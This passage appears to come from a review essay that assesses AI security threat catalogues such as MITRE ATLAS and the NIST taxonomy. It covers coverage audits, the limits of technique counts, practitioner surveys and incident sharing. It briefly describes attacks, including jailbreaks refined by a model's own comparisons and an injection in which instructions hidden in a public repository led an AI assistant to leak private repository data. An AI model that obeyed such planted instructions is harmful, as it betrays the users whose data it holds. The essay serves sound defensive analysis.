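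The abstract lists three kinds of threat as missing from ATLAS: stealing commercial language models through their public interfaces, leaks of memorised training data, and jailbreaks that use a model's own comparisons between answers to improve the next attempt. Six months earlier, Kiribuchi and colleagues had matched the first two, as model extraction and training-data extraction, to existing ATLAS entries. The third is a new way of producing a jailbreak, and ATLAS already had an entry for jailbreaks. These findings are better evidence that ATLAS lacked detail than that it had overlooked whole classes of attack.

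This search used a version of ATLAS with 52 techniques, about half as many as ATLAS had in May 2026. The most common problems in the code repositories were ordinary software flaws, such as memory errors and poor input checking. Those belong in a database of software vulnerabilities, so their absence from ATLAS is not a fault.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) presents Cisco's own framework after rating several others on seven dimensions, and gives Cisco's a "Yes" on all seven. It gives ATLAS a "No" for attacks on tools and groups of agents. That rating is hard to defend, since MITRE had already published its new agent techniques, and Nguyen and colleagues ranked an even older version of ATLAS first for trust exploitation between agents. Cisco has a commercial interest in the comparison, and readers can check little from such simple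 ratings.

In a fourth audit, *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) list 38 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. They included a threat only if there was documented evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in practice, which is a stricter test than the one for the list of 193. They conclude that existing frameworks do not cover these threats adequately, but the frameworks they assessed were ATT&CK, two OWASP lists and NIST's risk framework, not ATLAS or the NIST taxonomy.

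In one of their examples, instructions hidden in a public code repository led an AI assistant to leak data from private repositories. They argue that no single entry in any framework describes this attack adequately. ATLAS would normally record such an attack as a sequence of techniques, so the lack of a single entry would not necessarily be a gap.

### Why counting techniques can mislead

Security teams have used ATT&CK for much longer than ATLAS, and many companies measure their security by the share of ATT&CK techniques they cover. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined this practice in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* Endpoint products watch individual computers for signs of attack, using detection rules that often carry ATT&CK labels. The researchers compared the rules of three commercial providers, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, with Sigma, a volunteer-maintained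 rule set.

The study found that many ATT&CK techniques cannot be turned into workable detection rules. For example, a victim's computers cannot observe an attacker renting a server. Full coverage is therefore an unrealistic goal for detection products.

The labels were also inconsistent. At least two products had rules for each of 37 specific threats, but their technique labels were completely different 51% of the time and fully matched only 2.7% of the time. Comparing the techniques listed for two products therefore does not reliably show whether they detect the same malware.

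Even with consistent labels, coverage would not show how many attacks a defender stops. If each attack uses one technique, that share is

share stopped = Σ pₜ dₜ

Here pₜ is the share of attacks that use technique t, and dₜ is the share of those attacks the defender stops. The sum runs over all techniques. A coverage count treats every technique as equally common and every rule as perfect. Suppose a defender has rules for nine techniques out of ten, but attackers use the tenth in 60% of attacks, and the rules stop half of the rest. Coverage is 90%, but the defender stops only 20% of attacks.

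The same problem applies to ATLAS and may be worse there. McFadden and colleagues trained malware detectors on altered files, and the detectors resisted familiar alterations but mostly failed against unfamiliar ones. Both kinds of alteration would count as the same ATLAS technique, so a company that trained its detector this way could reasonably claim to cover evasion. Some ATLAS techniques are also hard to observe, such as preparing an attack offline on a surrogate model.

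Inconsistent labels also affect the NIST taxonomy. Kiribuchi and colleagues' data poisoning category corresponds to five NIST entries, and their prompt injection category corresponds to six. A company that defends against one kind of attack could therefore report covering one entry or several, depending on the catalogue. Kiribuchi and colleagues also criticise NIST for numbering indirect prompt injection and misaligned outputs separately, since they regard these as the same attack described by different goals. The overlap arises because NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker wants.

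### What practitioners say

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Twenty-five of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and wanted guidance. Microsoft cited this result when it helped launch the matrix that became ATLAS.

Later studies suggest that guidance alone is not enough. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers for *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats major"*. The barriers to defending models included lack of knowledge, difficulty in judging the risk, and employers who put other goals first. A catalogue can help with the first barrier and perhaps the second, but not the third.

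Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. The number of defences an organisation had in place depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This is some reason to think that accounts of real attacks could persuade companies to act, although the survey did not test whether reading a catalogue had that effect.

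In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners how they used AI, then compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks. All six attacks could apply to real systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that is seldom available in practice. A catalogue entry based on such research is more useful if it states what access the attacker needs, as both NIST and MITRE try to do.

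Chang and colleagues report that in more recent research by Cisco, 29% of companies said they were fully equipped against AI threats. This figure cannot show whether preparedness has improved since 2020, because the question and the sample were different. The companies also rated themselves, and those that know little about attacks on AI may be overconfident.

None of these studies measured whether a catalogue improved defences. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reports from its own experience that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". It recommends ATLAS as an aid to threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance how someone might attack a system. But its guide lists ATLAS under "Assess", the label for tools worth exploring, and gives no data on results.

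### Why incidents are hard to share

A catalogue gives companies a shared name for an attack, but one company benefits from another's experience only if it hears about the attack. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May 2026. The workshop report, IR 8621, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse and malfunction.

The summary in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as an area for future work. It also calls for better monitoring and evidence collection, and for clearer responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users. These problems are connected because a company that uses another firm's model may notice a harmful output but lack the records needed to explain it, and the developer that holds those records may not know that anything went wrong.

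Slides from the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish sharing from reporting. Sharing means that developers, researchers, governments and civil society continually exchange information to learn from one another. Reporting means formally notifying a designated authority of an incident that meets set criteria. A company could therefore meet every reporting duty without warning other companies that the same attack might work on them.

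Another set of slides, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, lists ATLAS but not NIST's own taxonomy of attacks among the existing resources for participants to examine. NIST planned to start with two projects, one to update its advice on responding to cyberattacks to cover attacks on AI, and one on incidents of misuse and malfunction.

Public databases do not yet fill the gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the main ones for the telecommunications company Orange. The AI vulnerability database AVID displayed 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports. The AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, but it includes accidents and wrongful arrests as well as attacks. Contributors often leave its optional classification fields empty, so searches by type of failure or attacker's intent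 will miss relevant cases.

Figures about attacks can also be hard to trace to their source. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset". ATLAS has far fewer than 500 case studies, so the figure cannot be a count of those.

Security companies commonly share exact fingerprints of malicious files, but this is difficult with adversarial examples because changing a single pixel or byte produces a different fingerprint. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore discuss ways to measure how similar a new item is to a known malicious one. Measuring similarity would help more against attacks that transfer with small changes, such as the prompt-injection templates from the agent competitions, than against a method rebuilt for another kind of data.

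Researchers can fill some of the gaps by asking companies directly. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), by Grosse and colleagues, combines published reports with newly collected cases, for a total of 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from not following established security and privacy practices. A catalogue that lists only attacks specific to AI would therefore omit some of what companies could learn from one another.

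### Criticisms and replies

Critics argue that catalogues lag behind attackers, encourage companies to tick boxes and do not tell them what to do first.

The criticism about delay is stronger for NIST, whose editions come out more than a year apart, than for MITRE, which updates ATLAS every month. NIST can fairly reply that it never meant the taxonomy to be exhaustive, which is explicit in the document, and that other standards need stable definitions. However, frequent releases make ATLAS harder to audit. Both the scoring of 16 frameworks and the December 2025 search used versions of ATLAS that MITRE had replaced before the papers appeared.

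Thoughtworks makes the opposite argument about box-ticking, that a lack of common terms reduces security to a checklist. Both arguments can be true, since common terms help a team discuss an attack it might otherwise overlook, while the ATT&CK research shows how easily people treat a list as a score. A company can reduce that risk by recording which attacks it tested and how often they succeeded, instead of only marking a technique as covered.

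The criticism that the catalogues don't set priorities is harder to answer. Neither the NIST taxonomy nor the maturity labels in ATLAS rank attacks by risk, although OWASP does rank ten risks to agents. For ATT&CK, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense offers a calculator that ranks techniques by how common they are, how many attacks depend on them and how much defenders can do about them. A similar ranking for ATLAS would need reliable data on how often attackers use each technique, and companies seldom share that data.

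### Whether catalogues reduce successful attacks

No published study measures whether organisations that use the NIST taxonomy or ATLAS suffer fewer successful attacks. Comparing users with non-users would not settle the question, because large companies with good security teams are more likely to use a catalogue. These companies may also attract more attackers and detect more attacks, which could make them look less secure.

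The closest thing to a test is a small experiment in the December 2025 study *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems*. Its system predicts how serious a software vulnerability is, using links between vulnerabilities, affected software, developers' discussions and attack techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS. For two weeks, a security centre with 16 analysts used the predictions to sort its alerts into three queues. Across 412 incidents, the average time before an analyst took action fell from 37 to 28 minutes, and the rate of false alarms did not change significantly.

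The catalogues may have contributed to this improvement. When the researchers removed any one kind of link from the system, its predictions matched standard severity ratings less closely. But the system's inputs already included the components of those ratings, so the match is weak evidence that the system had learned to recognise real danger. The experiment measured how quickly analysts responded, not how many attacks succeeded. It also tested the whole system, and sorting alerts by severity in some other way might have saved as much time.
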